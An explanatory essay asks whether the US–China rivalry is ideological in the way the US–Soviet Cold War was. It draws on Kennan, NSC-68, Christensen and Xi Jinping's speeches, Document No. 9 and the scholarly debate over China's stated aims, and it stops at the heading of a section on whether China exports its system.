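# Is the US–China rivalry ideological in the way the US–Soviet Cold War was?

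## What made the US–Soviet Cold War a contest of ideologies?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and between their allies, that began in 1945–47 and ended in 1989–91. The two states never went to war with each other, but they armed opposing sides in wars across Asia, Africa and Latin America, built nuclear arsenals that could have destroyed them both, and competed to bring other countries over to their own political and economic systems. The Soviet Union was a one-party state whose rulers professed Marxism-Leninism, the doctrine that capitalism must eventually give way to socialism everywhere, with a disciplined communist party leading the change. The United States was a capitalist democracy whose leaders held that people everywhere have a right to elected government and personal liberty. Both were universalist ideologies, meaning political creeds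 that claim to be right for every society and expect or seek to spread.

Since the late 2010s many writers have said that the United States and China are in a "new Cold War". People who hope the two countries will cooperate to avoid a disaster with artificial intelligence often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while they were still enemies. How far that precedent applies depends partly on whether the two rivalries are of the same kind, so it helps to know what made the first one ideological.

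### What each government claimed for everyone

By early 1946 the wartime alliance against Germany was breaking down, and the State Department asked George Kennan, the chargé d'affaires at its Moscow embassy, to explain Soviet behaviour. In his reply, *George Kennan's 'Long Telegram'* (1946), Kennan first set out what Soviet officials taught. He cited Stalin telling a group of American workers in 1927 that the world would divide into a socialist centre and a capitalist one, and that the battle between them would decide the fate of both systems everywhere. The party concluded from this that Soviet officials should build up their own country's strength, widen the quarrels among capitalist powers and turn any resulting war into revolution. Kennan concluded that the United States faced people who believed there could be "no permanent modus vivendi" (no lasting way to coexist) with it. According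 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram*, American policy had until then assumed that economic and diplomatic rewards would improve Soviet conduct. Kennan argued that they would not, because the causes of that conduct lay inside the Soviet system.

The American counterpart became public a year later. On 12 March 1947 President Harry Truman asked Congress for $400 million for Greece, whose government was fighting communist insurgents, and for Turkey. The Charlotte News (1947) reported that he urged haste because Britain could no longer afford the aid and the United Nations could not act quickly enough. His argument for the request covered the whole world. Truman (1947), in *Address given by President Truman to the US Congress*, said that nearly every nation had to choose between "alternative ways of life". One rested on majority will, free elections and individual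 liberty, and the other on the will of a minority who forced it on everyone else. He also said that totalitarian regimes imposed on free peoples undermine peace and "hence the security of the United States". By this reasoning, a change of regime in any country, including Greece, was a question of American defence.

Andrei Zhdanov, a Politburo member and close associate of Stalin, gave the Soviet reply that September to a meeting of European communist parties. His *Report on the international situation to the Cominform* (1947) described a world of two camps, an "imperialist" one led by the United States and a "democratic" one based on the Soviet Union. He said that Indonesia and Vietnam were associated with the Soviet camp, and that India, Egypt and Syria sympathised with it. South America, the Near East and China (then still under the Nationalists) supported the Americans, he said, because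 they depended on them. He called the Soviet Union the embodiment of "a new and superior social system" and said that its foreign policy reflected the hopes of progressive people everywhere. But he also said that capitalism and socialism would coexist for a long period and could cooperate if each side honoured its obligations. So even these sweeping ideological claims did not commit Moscow to immediate war or rule out agreements.

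The fullest American statement of the Cold War as an ideological contest was a secret National Security Council paper, *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950). Officials drafted it in early 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China. Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, had a leading part in the drafting, according to a National War College volume on his work. NSC 68 described the Soviet Union as unlike earlier states that had sought dominance, because it was "animated by a new fanatic faith, antithetical to our own". It argued that freedom undermines tyranny wherever people can see it, so Soviet rulers could not tolerate free societies indefinitely, even distant ones. It concluded that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". Its example was Czechoslovakia, where communists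 had taken full power in 1948. NSC 68 acknowledged that the country's material resources were already at Moscow's disposal before then, but judged that the United States had suffered a worse loss on "the intangible scale of values".

NSC-68 says that a free society welcomes diversity and feels no compulsion to make other societies conform to it, but it also calls for "a fundamental change in the nature of the Soviet system" and predicts no lasting relief from the crisis without one. It does not resolve this tension. The hope was that forces inside Soviet society would bring about most of the change, which was a milder plan than world revolution but still required the Soviet government to become a different kind of government.

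### From doctrine to policy

Claims like these became policy through what political scientists call regime promotion, a state's effort to install or support its own kind of political system in other countries.

The Soviet Union had an organisation for this contest. Stalin had dissolved the Communist International, which was founded to promote world revolution, in 1943, but the meeting at which Zhdanov spoke set up a smaller successor, the Communist Information Bureau, or Cominform. In its founding resolution, the Cominform (1947) brought together nine parties, including those of France and Italy, to exchange experience and, where necessary, coordinate their activity "on foundations of mutual agreement". In practice, according to the European history archive CVCE (2011), Moscow used the bureau to keep close control of Western communist parties. The Cominform soon expelled Yugoslavia's communists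 for deviating from the Soviet line, even though it was based in their capital. Its manifesto also singled out democratic socialists such as Clement Attlee and Léon Blum, denouncing them as traitors. They competed with the communists for the same voters, and an ideology that claimed to be universal could not accept a rival form of socialism.

Communist rule in Eastern Europe depended on the Soviet army's presence as well as party organisation. Communist governments took over across the region by 1948, and when reformers in Prague loosened party control twenty years later, Soviet tanks ended the reforms. Under the Brezhnev Doctrine that followed, Moscow committed itself to act the same way wherever it judged socialism to be at risk. According to Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis's 2021 essay *The New Cold War*, the doctrine alarmed other communist leaders more than it reassured them. Mao Zedong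 secretly began planning his opening to Washington, and by the time Soviet forces entered Afghanistan in 1979, Moscow had few allies left and could rely on none of them.

The United States was less consistent about the kind of regime it promoted. Marshall Plan money helped rebuild democracies in Western Europe. But the CIA helped organise coups that removed elected leaders, leaving a monarch in charge in Iran in 1953 and a military officer in Guatemala in 1954. In 1961 it landed Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in a failed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. It is fair to say that Washington preferred democracies but settled for anti-communists. Both superpowers also armed movements fighting for power. Moscow supplied North Vietnam and the Marxist side in Angola, while Washington supplied Afghan insurgents and the Nicaraguan contras. The superpowers did not control every intervention. Brands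 and Gaddis count Cuba's interventions in Africa in 1975–77 among the cases in which a smaller state pursued its own agenda and damaged relations between the superpowers.

### Did ideology drive policy, or dress up interests?

None of this settles whether leaders acted because of their ideologies. Kramer (1999) noted in *Ideology and the Cold War* that Western scholars had never agreed on the question. Shorten (2017) sorts historians into the usual three schools. Roughly, orthodox historians blamed Soviet expansion, revisionists blamed the American search for markets and influence, and post-revisionists blamed both sides and put more weight on each government's fear for its security.

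The sceptical case draws mainly on realism, the theory that states compete for power and safety because no government stands above them, whatever their rulers believe. On a realist reading, the Second World War left two great powers facing each other across a ruined Europe, and they would have quarrelled whatever their ideologies. Kennan partly supports this reading. He traced the Kremlin's outlook to a traditional Russian sense of insecurity much older than communism, and called Marxism the "fig leaf" of the leaders' moral and intellectual respectability. Gaddis, quoted in an essay reprinted by the Sri Lankan Daily News, wrote that after the war Stalin wanted security first for himself, then for his regime, then for his country, and last for his ideology.

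There is reason for the same suspicion about American rhetoric. Senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly advised Truman to play on the public's fear when requesting aid for Greece and Turkey, according to Milestone Documents' *Truman Doctrine*. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, admitted in his memoirs that NSC-68 was meant to bludgeon the minds of senior officials into action. Alliances did not always follow ideology either. Mao remained a communist as he went from ally of Moscow to tacit ally of Washington.

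The opening of Soviet and East European archives in the 1990s led many historians to put more weight on ideology. During the Cold War they had worked mainly from Western documents, which shaped their conclusions, as *International History and International Relations theory* (2000) points out. Gaddis later called some of his own earlier judgements "wrong". According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The New Cold War History* (1998), historians who had once treated the conflict as an ordinary clash of great powers, and measured power in material terms, were now giving ideas a larger part in it. One reason was that dictators like Stalin and Mao could act on illusions for years because nobody near them could object.

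The political scientist Nigel Gould-Davies argued in 1999 that an ideological state can be cautious, because a creed can fix a government's goals and leave it free to be patient about the means. In his view, realists wrongly assumed that a truly ideological state would be reckless and refuse all compromise, so when they found Stalin cautious they concluded that he did not mean what he said. Kennan had also seen that caution and ideology were compatible. In a single telegram, he wrote that Soviet power took no unnecessary risks and withdrew when it met strong resistance, and warned that no one should underrate the importance of dogma. Westad (2019), in *The Sources of Chinese Conduct*, reads Kennan as saying that the ideology was real and that, together with insecurity, it drove Soviet expansion.

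Eastern Europe is a good test of whether security or ideology drove Soviet policy. If Moscow had wanted only a buffer against another invasion, obedient neighbours would have been enough. Finland deferred to Moscow in foreign policy and kept its parliament and private businesses, so such an arrangement was possible. Elsewhere, Stalin had local communists collectivise farms, nationalise industry and put rival politicians on trial. Security alone does not explain those policies.

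The realist case is stronger for the end of the Cold War than for its beginning. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth argue that changes in the structure of global production put material pressure on Moscow, and that this pressure shaped Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s much more than scholars who credit new ideas had allowed.

Neither side is entirely right. Power explains fairly well why the two states became rivals and why each usually backed down when the other was strong and determined, but it explains much less about what they fought over. A government that cared only about material strength would not have written the NSC-68 passage on Czechoslovakia, even to pressure its own officials, because the argument would not have persuaded them.

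### The argument over a "new Cold War"

Brands and Gaddis answer "yes and no" to whether the world is entering a new cold war. They say yes if the term means a protracted international rivalry, of which history has many, but no if it means the US–Soviet Cold War, which had particular adversaries and issues, including its ideological clashes. They see sharpening distinctions between autocracies and democracies today, but in a quite different context. Their yes therefore leaves out most of what made the original Cold War ideological.

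Some realists see a new cold war between the US and China but don't explain it by ideology. John Mearsheimer's *The Inevitable Rivalry*, in Foreign Affairs, defines this cold war as "an intense security competition" and argues that China is doing what any rising power would do. So people can agree that there is a new cold war but disagree about whether ideology has anything to do with it.

Writers who reject the idea that a second Cold War has begun differ in how firmly they reject it. Westad takes the comparison seriously enough to borrow his title from Kennan's 1947 article, "The Sources of Soviet Conduct". The historian Melvyn Leffler argued in 2019 that the original Cold War grew out of the unusual conditions of 1945, such as power vacuums in Germany and Japan and collapsing colonial empires, which do not exist around China today. Thomas Christensen, a Columbia political scientist who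 worked on China policy at the State Department from 2006 to 2008, rejects the idea most firmly. In *No New Cold War* (2020), he grants that the competition is real and dangerous but argues that it lacks three elements of the older one.

The first is a global ideological struggle to win over third countries. Christensen describes Beijing as agnostic about how other states govern themselves. In his view, it cares first about their attitude to Communist Party rule in China, then their position on its territorial disputes, and then economic cooperation. He says he would reconsider if China trained authoritarian parties inside democracies to seize power, supported coups, or tried to discredit democracy in places it does not claim as its own territory.

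The second element missing from the US–China rivalry is separate economies. In the 1950s and 1960s Washington tried to limit economic contact with the Soviet Union and its allies and, if possible, to cripple their economies. Doing the same to China would be far harder, because manufacturers there finish products from parts made in several countries. Christensen cites Chinese figures from 2016 in which eight of China's ten largest trading partners were the United States and seven of its allies and security partners. Economic pressure on China would also depend on third countries. Christensen quotes the chairman of Hitachi, who said that Japan could not exist if it treated China as an enemy.

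The third feature is a pair of opposed alliance systems. During the Cold War, much of the world belonged to a bloc, a group of states tied by alliance, trade and a shared political system, and largely closed to the rival group. China has one formal ally, North Korea, and a strong security partnership with Pakistan. Its relationship with Russia matters more but falls short of an alliance. Christensen notes that Russia sells advanced weapons to Vietnam and India, which both have territorial disputes with China. The United States has more than 60 allies and security partners, but he thinks almost none of them would join an effort to hold back China's economy.

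The most useful part of Christensen's argument is his account of how the three elements work together. A shared creed gives a great power friends in places its own forces cannot reach. Separate economies mean those friends lose little by picking a side. Opposed alliances then turn local conflicts into tests of strength between nuclear powers. Christensen expects that a US–China rivalry with all three would move from the sea, where most of the disputes between China and its neighbours now lie, to land borders like the 38th parallel in Korea. Clashes there would be less frequent but much harder to keep from escalating. In the summary of his 2020 report from Columbia's Weatherhead East Asian Institute, he argues that the third element is unlikely because the first two are absent. He also thinks that no single government can create a Cold War by declaring one, because many states together produced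 the original.

Some of his evidence is out of date. He found it hard to imagine direct Chinese involvement in Russia's struggle with Ukraine, but since the full-scale invasion of 2022, Chinese trade and components have done much to sustain Russia's war economy, even without Chinese troops. His list is also a limited measure of ideological rivalry, because only its first element is about ideas. Two states could trade heavily and still be ideological enemies, or divide the world into hostile alliances for reasons unrelated to doctrine.

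### Four marks of an ideological rivalry

Historical analogies mislead when someone notices a real likeness between two cases, then assumes they share other features without comparing them. The United States and China are both nuclear powers with opposed political systems, as the United States and the Soviet Union were, but it does not follow that two blocs will form, that containment will work, or that the rivalry will end peacefully after forty years. A syndicated column in the Oman Observer distinguishes between two uses of the phrase "cold war". It already fits as a name for intense and prolonged competition, but its use as a historical analogy has to be argued for. A reviewer in The New Republic complains that foreign policy writers have kept invoking the Cold War ever since it ended. One earlier writer recognized that stateless terrorists were a very different threat from the Soviet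 empire, yet still tried to draw lessons from the Cold War. The reviewer calls Brands the latest to fall back on such thinking, in a book that applies it to China and Russia.

The mistake of assuming that what worked in the Cold War will work with China can comfort people as easily as it frightens them. The argument that Washington and Beijing can reach agreement because Washington and Moscow did has the same structure as the argument that the United States can contain China because it contained the Soviet Union. Pointing out the limits of the comparison does not mean playing down the challenge from China. RAND's *Is This the Beginning of a New Cold War?* (2018) makes this point directly, explaining that the purpose is to show that the United States will have to manage this challenge differently.

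The remedy is to compare the cases feature by feature. The doctrines and conduct of the early Cold War suggest four features that an observer can look for in any pair of rivals:

1. A universal claim. The ruling doctrine holds that one political system is right for every society. What leaders tell their own officials and party members is better evidence of this than what they tell foreigners.
2. Regime promotion. The state works to install or protect its own kind of system abroad, through party networks, money, weapons, coups or invasion. Trading with dictators does not count if the same state trades with democracies on the same terms.
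3. Alignment by political system. Governments choose their partners by how those partners are governed, and stick to the choice when it costs them something.
4. Fear of the rival's example. Rulers believe that the other system, simply by existing where their own people can see it, undermines their hold on power.

These are matters of degree, and even the US–Soviet contest did not fully meet all of them. Both governments made the universal claim and promoted regimes, although the United States often settled for any government that kept communists out. Alignment by political system was strong in the 1950s, despite Yugoslavia being outside the Soviet camp from 1948, but it later weakened badly, and China worked with the United States from the early 1970s. Christensen mainly contrasts the US–China rivalry with the first two decades of the Cold War, when the camps were clearest. Anyone who compares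 China with the Cold War should say which decade they mean.

Soviet leaders feared the West's example more than American leaders feared the Soviet one. In his 1946 Long Telegram, Kennan argued that Russian rulers had always dreaded "what would happen if Russians learned truth about world without", because their kind of rule could not stand comparison with the West. NSC-68 based its whole theory of Soviet hostility on that dread and insisted that free societies had no equivalent. That was too confident, since Americans were losing their jobs over suspected communist sympathies within a few years of the telegram. Kennan had ended it by warning that the greatest danger in dealing with Soviet communism was that Americans would "allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping".

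This fourth mark can also appear without the other three. A government may be terrified of a foreign ideology without wanting to export one of its own. Christensen sees something close to this in Beijing's treatment of Hong Kong and Taiwan, where a working democracy on territory that China claims threatens the party's legitimacy far more than one in North America or Western Europe does. Such a rivalry would be ideological, but mostly in a defensive way, and Zhdanov's division of the world into two camps would describe it poorly.

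## What does the Chinese Communist Party say it wants?

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 and has about 100 million members. It professes Marxism-Leninism, as the Soviet party did, and its constitution still names communism as its ultimate goal. But a party can keep a creed on paper long after it stops acting on it, so this alone does not make the rivalry with the United States ideological. Its leaders' writings since 2012 are strong evidence that they fear the Western example, and much weaker evidence that they think their own system is right for everyone.

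### What Xi told his own officials

Xi Jinping became the Party's general secretary in November 2012. On 5 January 2013 he gave a closed-door speech to the new Central Committee, the few hundred senior officials who formally lead the Party between congresses. The Party printed a very short version in a book of his speeches, and its main theoretical journal, Qiushi, published a much longer one in 2019. Tanner Greer, who translated the longer version in Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), warned that outsiders do not know what the Party changed before publishing it. Such a text is still important evidence, because Xi was telling the people who carry out his policies what to believe.

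In the official English text of *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), Xi said that capitalism was doomed, that socialism would prevail worldwide and that the trend was irreversible. Stalin had told American workers something similar in 1927, but Xi drew quite different conclusions. He quoted Deng Xiaoping, who launched China's market reforms, as saying that building socialism could take several dozen generations, and pointed out that only seventy-odd generations had passed since Confucius. Until then, Xi said, capitalism would keep correcting its faults, and Western countries would lead in technology and military power for a long time. He told officials to prepare for long-term "cooperation and rivalry between the two social systems", to learn from the capitalist countries and to concentrate on China's own development.

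Xi said that no development path suits every country, and he did not ask anyone to spread socialism abroad. He retold an old story about a young man who went to Handan to learn how people walked there, but never mastered it, forgot his own way of walking and had to crawl home. Xi aimed the story at people who wanted China to copy the West, but the same reasoning applies to copying China. Still, he expected China's path to have more influence on the world as its strengths became obvious.

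Some of the alarm about this speech depends on the translation. In Greer's version, Xi looks forward to a future in which China will "have the dominant position". In the official version, China will win "the competitive edge". The Chinese word, *youshi*, usually means an advantage, so the official version is closer here. But Greer is closer on another phrase in the same sentence, where Xi calls for a socialism "superior to capitalism" and the official translators wrote only that it should have "more strengths". Xi clearly wanted to outperform the capitalist countries, but it is less clear that he wanted to rule over them.

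Xi also discussed why the Soviet Union fell. He said the Soviet party had repudiated its own history, including Lenin and Stalin, until its local organisations stopped working and the army stopped obeying it. If China had rejected Mao completely, he argued, the Chinese Communist Party would not have survived either. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia who has written a book on Xi's thought, said in a talk published by China Books Review (2024) that the Soviet party's collapse had "deeply traumatized" Xi. According to Rudd, Xi sees ideology and Leninist discipline as part of what holds China together.

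### Document No. 9

In April 2013 the Party's General Office sent officials around the country a notice, which became known as Document No. 9, about ideas it considered dangerous. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text, and ChinaFile published an English translation, *Document 9* (2013).

The notice lists seven "false ideological trends". Five are the promotion of constitutional democracy, "universal values", civil society, free-market economics and Western ideas about journalism. The other two are "historical nihilism", the Party's name for accounts of its past that make it look illegitimate, and questioning whether China's system is still socialist. The General Office explained how each could weaken the Party. It said, for example, that civil society groups could push the Party out of its leading role in local communities, and that a free press would create an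 opening for hostile ideas.

The passage on universal values is the most relevant to the comparison with the Cold War. The General Office objected to the claim that Western freedom, democracy and human rights apply to all humanity. It also acknowledged that the West's long lead in economics, science and military power made such arguments "confusing and deceptive". So the Party worried that Chinese people would draw conclusions about the West's political system from its success. In 1946, Kennan had described much the same worry among Soviet rulers.

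According to the notice, these ideas reached China through the internet, underground channels, university classrooms, foreign embassies and Western NGOs. It warned of "Color Revolutions", popular uprisings like those that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. Officials were to keep the media under Party control and give no outlet to views the Party considered incorrect. ChinaFile's editors reported that the notice was followed by a harsh crackdown on human rights lawyers, media outlets and academics.

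The editors weren't sure in 2013 whether the notice reflected the views of the whole leadership or of one faction. Xi's January speech makes it more likely that the whole leadership shared them. In the speech, he had complained about critics who called China's system "capitalist socialism", "state capitalism" or "new bureaucratic capitalism", and the notice attacks exactly those three labels. Someone may have edited the speech before 2019, but if so, the Party still chose to put Xi's name to the same complaint.

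As well as Western ideas, the notice criticised people on the left who said that market reform had gone too far and that China had strayed from socialism. The Party was keeping foreign ideas out, but it was also defending its sole right to decide what socialism means.

Document No. 9 shows the Party's fear of its rival's example about as clearly as anything from the Soviet Union did. But its instructions all concern domestic matters, such as how to train officials and manage the internet, and none of them is about winning foreigners over to a Chinese alternative.

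### A "new option" for other countries

Xi's report to the Party Congress in October 2017 is the best evidence that the Party's ambitions had grown. The general secretary's report to the congress, which meets every five years, is the most authoritative statement of the Party's aims. In *Report at 2017 19th Party Congress* (2018), Xi said that Chinese socialism was "blazing a new trail for other developing countries" and that it offered "a new option" to nations that wanted to develop faster and keep their independence. He also said that China was moving closer to "center stage".

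On a modest reading, Xi was telling poor countries that they could get richer without taking political orders from the West. He was offering an option that countries could turn down, and many governments would like faster growth whatever their political system. But Xi said that China's "system", as well as its economic path, had helped to blaze the trail, and elsewhere in the report he called the Party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism. A country that copied the system as well as the economic path would end up under a communist party. Xi did not say that any country should do this, but his words allow that reading.

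Six weeks later he spoke in Beijing to representatives of nearly 300 political parties from more than 120 countries. The Belt and Road Portal's *Xi calls on world political parties to build community with shared future* (2017) reports that he said the Party would neither import foreign models nor export its own, and would not ask other countries to copy what China did. He invited 15,000 members of foreign parties to visit over the next five years. He also said the Party would study the "law of social development for humanity" and share it with others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every country has its own path.

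A denial like this deserves some suspicion. In 1936 Stalin told the American newspaper publisher Roy Howard that exporting revolution was nonsense, and that each country would make its own revolution if it wanted one. By 1948 he had installed communist governments across Eastern Europe. Xi's statement proves little by itself, but it is useful because anyone can compare it with what China does later.

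The Global Civilization Initiative, which Xi announced in March 2023, is the fullest version of the Party's message to foreigners. In his speech, *Join Hands on the Path Towards Modernization* (2023), Xi named peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom as the "common values of humanity". He asked countries to appreciate how different civilisations understand these values and to stop imposing their own values or models on others.

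Xi's "common values" are consistent with Document No. 9, which treated universal values as a threat, because they let each government decide what a word like "democracy" means. People who believe in universal values can use that word to criticise a government that doesn't hold free elections. Under common values, every government can say that it is democratic in its own way, and outsiders have no standing to disagree. Xi asked nations to stop judging each other's ways of life, whereas Truman's 1947 speech asked them to choose between two.

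That request isn't neutral, because it would protect one-party states from criticism and rule out one of the main things democracies say to them. Xi was more boastful elsewhere in the speech, calling Chinese modernisation "a new form of human advancement". Gao Xiang, president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went a little further in *Unveiling the Laws of the Rise and Fall of Civilizations*, arguing that China's experience shows there are workable paths to modernity beyond the Western capitalist model. That doesn't imply that every country should take the Chinese path. The official line had not changed by June 2026, when China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT, 2026) was still presenting the initiative as a call to respect the diversity of civilisations.

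### Counting the Party's words

In *What Does China Want?* (2025), the political scientists Kang, Wong and Chan tried to avoid selective quotation by drawing on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They concluded that China is a "status quo power", meaning one that broadly accepts the existing international order, and that it worries more about the stability of its own regime than about the outside world.

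*What Does China Want?*, whose introduction Pekingnology reprinted, uses computer-assisted text analysis to follow China's stated goals over time. Its main sources are People's Daily, the newspaper of the Central Committee; Qiushi; and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. It concentrates on the expressions "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". People often cite the first two as signs of hostility and often dismiss the third.

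"Struggle" mostly referred to problems at home, such as corruption and poverty, according to a reader's review posted with the Sinica Podcast interview of the three authors. Xi's 2017 report fits this finding. When he told Party members to prepare for a "great struggle", he listed threats to the Party's leadership, harm to people's interests, obstacles to reform, attempts to split China and various other risks. Only part of that list concerns foreign countries.

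*What China Doesn't Want*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), reports that the phrase about the East rising had appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles, and that Xi often followed it by saying that China did not intend to change or replace the United States. They also analysed 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States, and found that cooperation was the main theme. They closely read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, in Chinese and English, and found no stated wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

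One of their examples, an internal speech Xi gave in 2023, matters more than the counts. In it, he praised China's development as a model for poorer countries but emphasised that it could not be exported. He was not trying to reassure foreigners, so the remark is better evidence than his similar promise to foreign parties in 2017.

From this, Kang and colleagues concluded that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited", and that China cares about its borders, its foreign trade and its control over places it regards as Chinese, including Taiwan. They supported the argument with history that doesn't depend on official statements. For example, China gave up land to settle its border with North Korea in the 1960s, and signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000.

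The article attracted a lot of criticism, and four letters about it appeared in the same journal the following summer, in *Correspondence* (2026), by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argued that counting how often a term appears can miss important evidence, because Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. In his 2023 speech on civilisations, for example, Xi condemned hegemony, the "Cold War mentality" and countries that stoke confrontation "in the name of democracy", but never named the United States, so a search for speeches that mention the country would miss it. Such a search would be more likely to find speeches for summits and state visits, where leaders tend to talk about cooperation.

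Counting can also understate important statements that are rare. The "new option" passage is a couple of sentences in a report that took Xi more than three hours to read out. It would hardly affect a count, but specialists have argued about it ever since.

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in his own letter in *Correspondence*, raised the more basic objection that the data show what China says it wants, which may not be what it actually wants. Kang and colleagues had acknowledged in the article that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but argued that they are at least what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answered that this is still not the same as what its leaders believe.

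According to one passage in the letters, China has become more willing to take risks as it has grown stronger, even if its goals haven't changed, and the article seriously neglected China's clashes with its neighbours. That is a fair criticism of the claim that China poses little military danger. It has less to do with ideology, since a country can fight over a reef without caring how its neighbour is governed. Rush Doshi and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou also contributed letters, and Kang, Wong and Chan replied in the same issue.

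### What propaganda can show

A former Pentagon official, quoted by Pekingnology, asked when reputable journals would stop publishing studies of China's intentions based on its own propaganda. Pekingnology replied that such critics treat peaceful statements as lies and threatening ones as the truth, when they should apply the same test to both.

A reasonable test of a government's statements is whether a government with different intentions would have said something different. China's promises never to seek hegemony do badly on this test, because China would probably make them whether or not it meant them. As one reader pointed out in a comment on the Pekingnology article, countries rarely announce that they want to dominate others, and imperial Japan talked about a "co-prosperity sphere" while it conquered its neighbours.

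Pekingnology also argued that repeating a message to 1.4 billion people makes it hard to contradict later. This argument has some merit, but a government that controls the press can change its message quickly. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 after his government had spent years telling Soviet citizens that fascism was their great enemy.

Instructions to officials are more informative because the Party needs people to act on them. Daniel Tobin, an American China specialist who thinks Beijing's ambitions are very large, argues in The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* that Chinese institutions have to justify their work in the terms of the official ideology, and that officials have to study it and show how they are applying it. But this also counts against the idea that the Party has a mission to convert the world. If its leaders wanted millions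 of officials to help spread communism, they would have to tell them so. Soviet leaders openly and often told their followers to do this. Xi's 2013 speech and Document No. 9 tell Chinese officials to have faith, develop the country and keep dangerous ideas out.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because a small secret programme could leave little trace in documents like these, and leaders can change their minds. Such texts are better evidence of what a party is asking its members to do now than of what it might want in thirty years.

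### The case that the ambitions are larger

Rudd, Tobin and Doshi all read the Party's documents closely and find them more worrying than Kang and colleagues do, though the three make different arguments.

Rudd argues in *On Xi Jinping* that Xi's worldview drives China's behaviour at home and abroad, and differs significantly from that of earlier leaders. Rudd calls it "Marxist Nationalism" and says Xi has moved politics towards Leninism, the economy towards Marxism and foreign policy towards nationalism. *China's Leninist*, a review of the book in TheArticle, describes the main change as the return of ideology as a way of organising policy and thinking about the world. This helps to explain some decisions that would be puzzling if the Party cared only about growth, such as its crackdown on private technology companies from 2020.

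Tobin goes further in CSIS's *How Xi Jinping's "New Era" Should Have Ended U.S. Debate* (2020). He thinks the Party has pursued the same goal since Mao, which is to make China a leading power and to show that socialism got it there. He rejects the common view that it is a nervous government trying to stay in power. The Party's leaders sounded modest in the 1990s because China was weak and socialism had just collapsed in Europe, but every leader after Mao promised that socialism would eventually prove superior. When Xi started talking about a new trail for developing countries, he was openly stating a hope the Party had long held.

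Tobin then explains why this should bring China into conflict with the United States. The Party believes that the present international order threatens its rule, because that order favours democracy and American alliances back it with force. Beijing would prefer an order based on state sovereignty, with no pressure to democratise and no American alliance system. Tobin argues that the Party also wants other countries to recognise China's success as a moral victory for socialism. The two Cold War blocs largely kept separate sets of rules, but China and the United States cannot, because they live in one connected world.

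He also thought it premature to conclude in 2020 that China would not export its system just because it hadn't done so yet. The Party's goal of becoming a global leader in influence is for the middle of this century. He noted that someone who checked in 1993 on the modernisation goals the Party set in the late 1980s would have seen little progress.

Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, focuses mainly on power and international order. In his book *The Long Game* (2021), he used Party texts to argue that China has a long-term strategy to displace the United States as world leader. He says China began by weakening American influence in Asia after the Cold War, started to build its own influence there after the 2008 financial crisis, and extended the effort worldwide from about 2016. He made a similar case to Congress in *Examining Policies to Counter China* (2025).

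Tobin is right that fear alone doesn't explain the Party's language, because a government that only wanted to be left alone would have no reason to talk about the future of world socialism. He is also right that American and Chinese political values conflict, and that the two governments disagree about which values international rules should reflect. The rivalry is ideological if those differences are enough to make it so.

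But a country can want others to admire its system without wanting them to adopt it. Much of what Tobin describes is a desire for recognition, which is closer to wanting status than to wanting converts. The order he says Beijing wants would leave room for democracies, monarchies and military governments, as long as none of them tried to change China. His warning about the future is sensible, but it isn't evidence of what the Party wants today. If exporting the model would confirm his view, but not exporting it would only mean it is too early to tell, then the fact that China hasn't exported it so far can't count against him.

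Even if Doshi's argument is entirely correct, it doesn't settle the question either. China could want to replace the United States as the leading power without caring how other countries are governed. Britain and Germany competed for power before 1914, and neither tried to convert the world to its form of government.

### Two different claims about ideology

The evidence that the Chinese Communist Party is ideological is very strong. Xi requires officials to study Marxism, blames the fall of the Soviet Union on lost belief and treats foreign political ideas as a danger to the state. But he could do all of this without thinking that Brazil or Kenya should have a communist party in charge. It therefore does not prove that China is waging an ideological struggle for the world, though people often treat it as proof.

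The second claim holds only if the Party has a universalist ideology like the Soviet one. The Soviets believed that socialism would win worldwide, that it should follow a single pattern, and that they had a duty to spread it. Xi still predicts the worldwide victory, but he has rejected the idea of a single pattern, both in public and to his own officials, and he hasn't given the Party a duty to spread its system. The prediction still matters because it gives officials a reason to believe that history is on their side, but it puts little pressure on foreign policy because the victory may be dozens of generations away.

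The nationalist half of Rudd's "Marxist Nationalism" is even harder to export. Xi's central promise is the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". A worker in Indonesia could believe in world revolution and feel that it was partly about her, but she has no such reason to care about China's rejuvenation.

The Party once had a message for everyone. In 1965 Lin Biao, Mao's defence minister, published an essay called *Long Live the Victory of People's War!* He compared North America and Western Europe to cities, and Asia, Africa and Latin America to the countryside around them. Revolutionaries would surround the cities of the world just as Mao's armies had surrounded the cities of China. This was a universal claim of the Soviet kind, clearly different from Xi's language. The Party gave up this worldwide revolutionary mission within a couple of decades, which weakens Kang and colleagues' claim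 that China's aims are enduring, at least where ideology is concerned. Presumably the Party could also take up such a mission again.

A party that is ideological mainly at home can still cause trouble for other countries. Document No. 9 says that dangerous ideas enter China through overseas publications, foreign embassies and NGOs. If so, protecting the Party may mean pressuring foreign publishers, silencing critics who live abroad or rewriting the international rules that those critics appeal to. China could do all of this without asking any country to become communist, although this would be easier where the government already thought the same way.

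## Does China spread its political system abroad?

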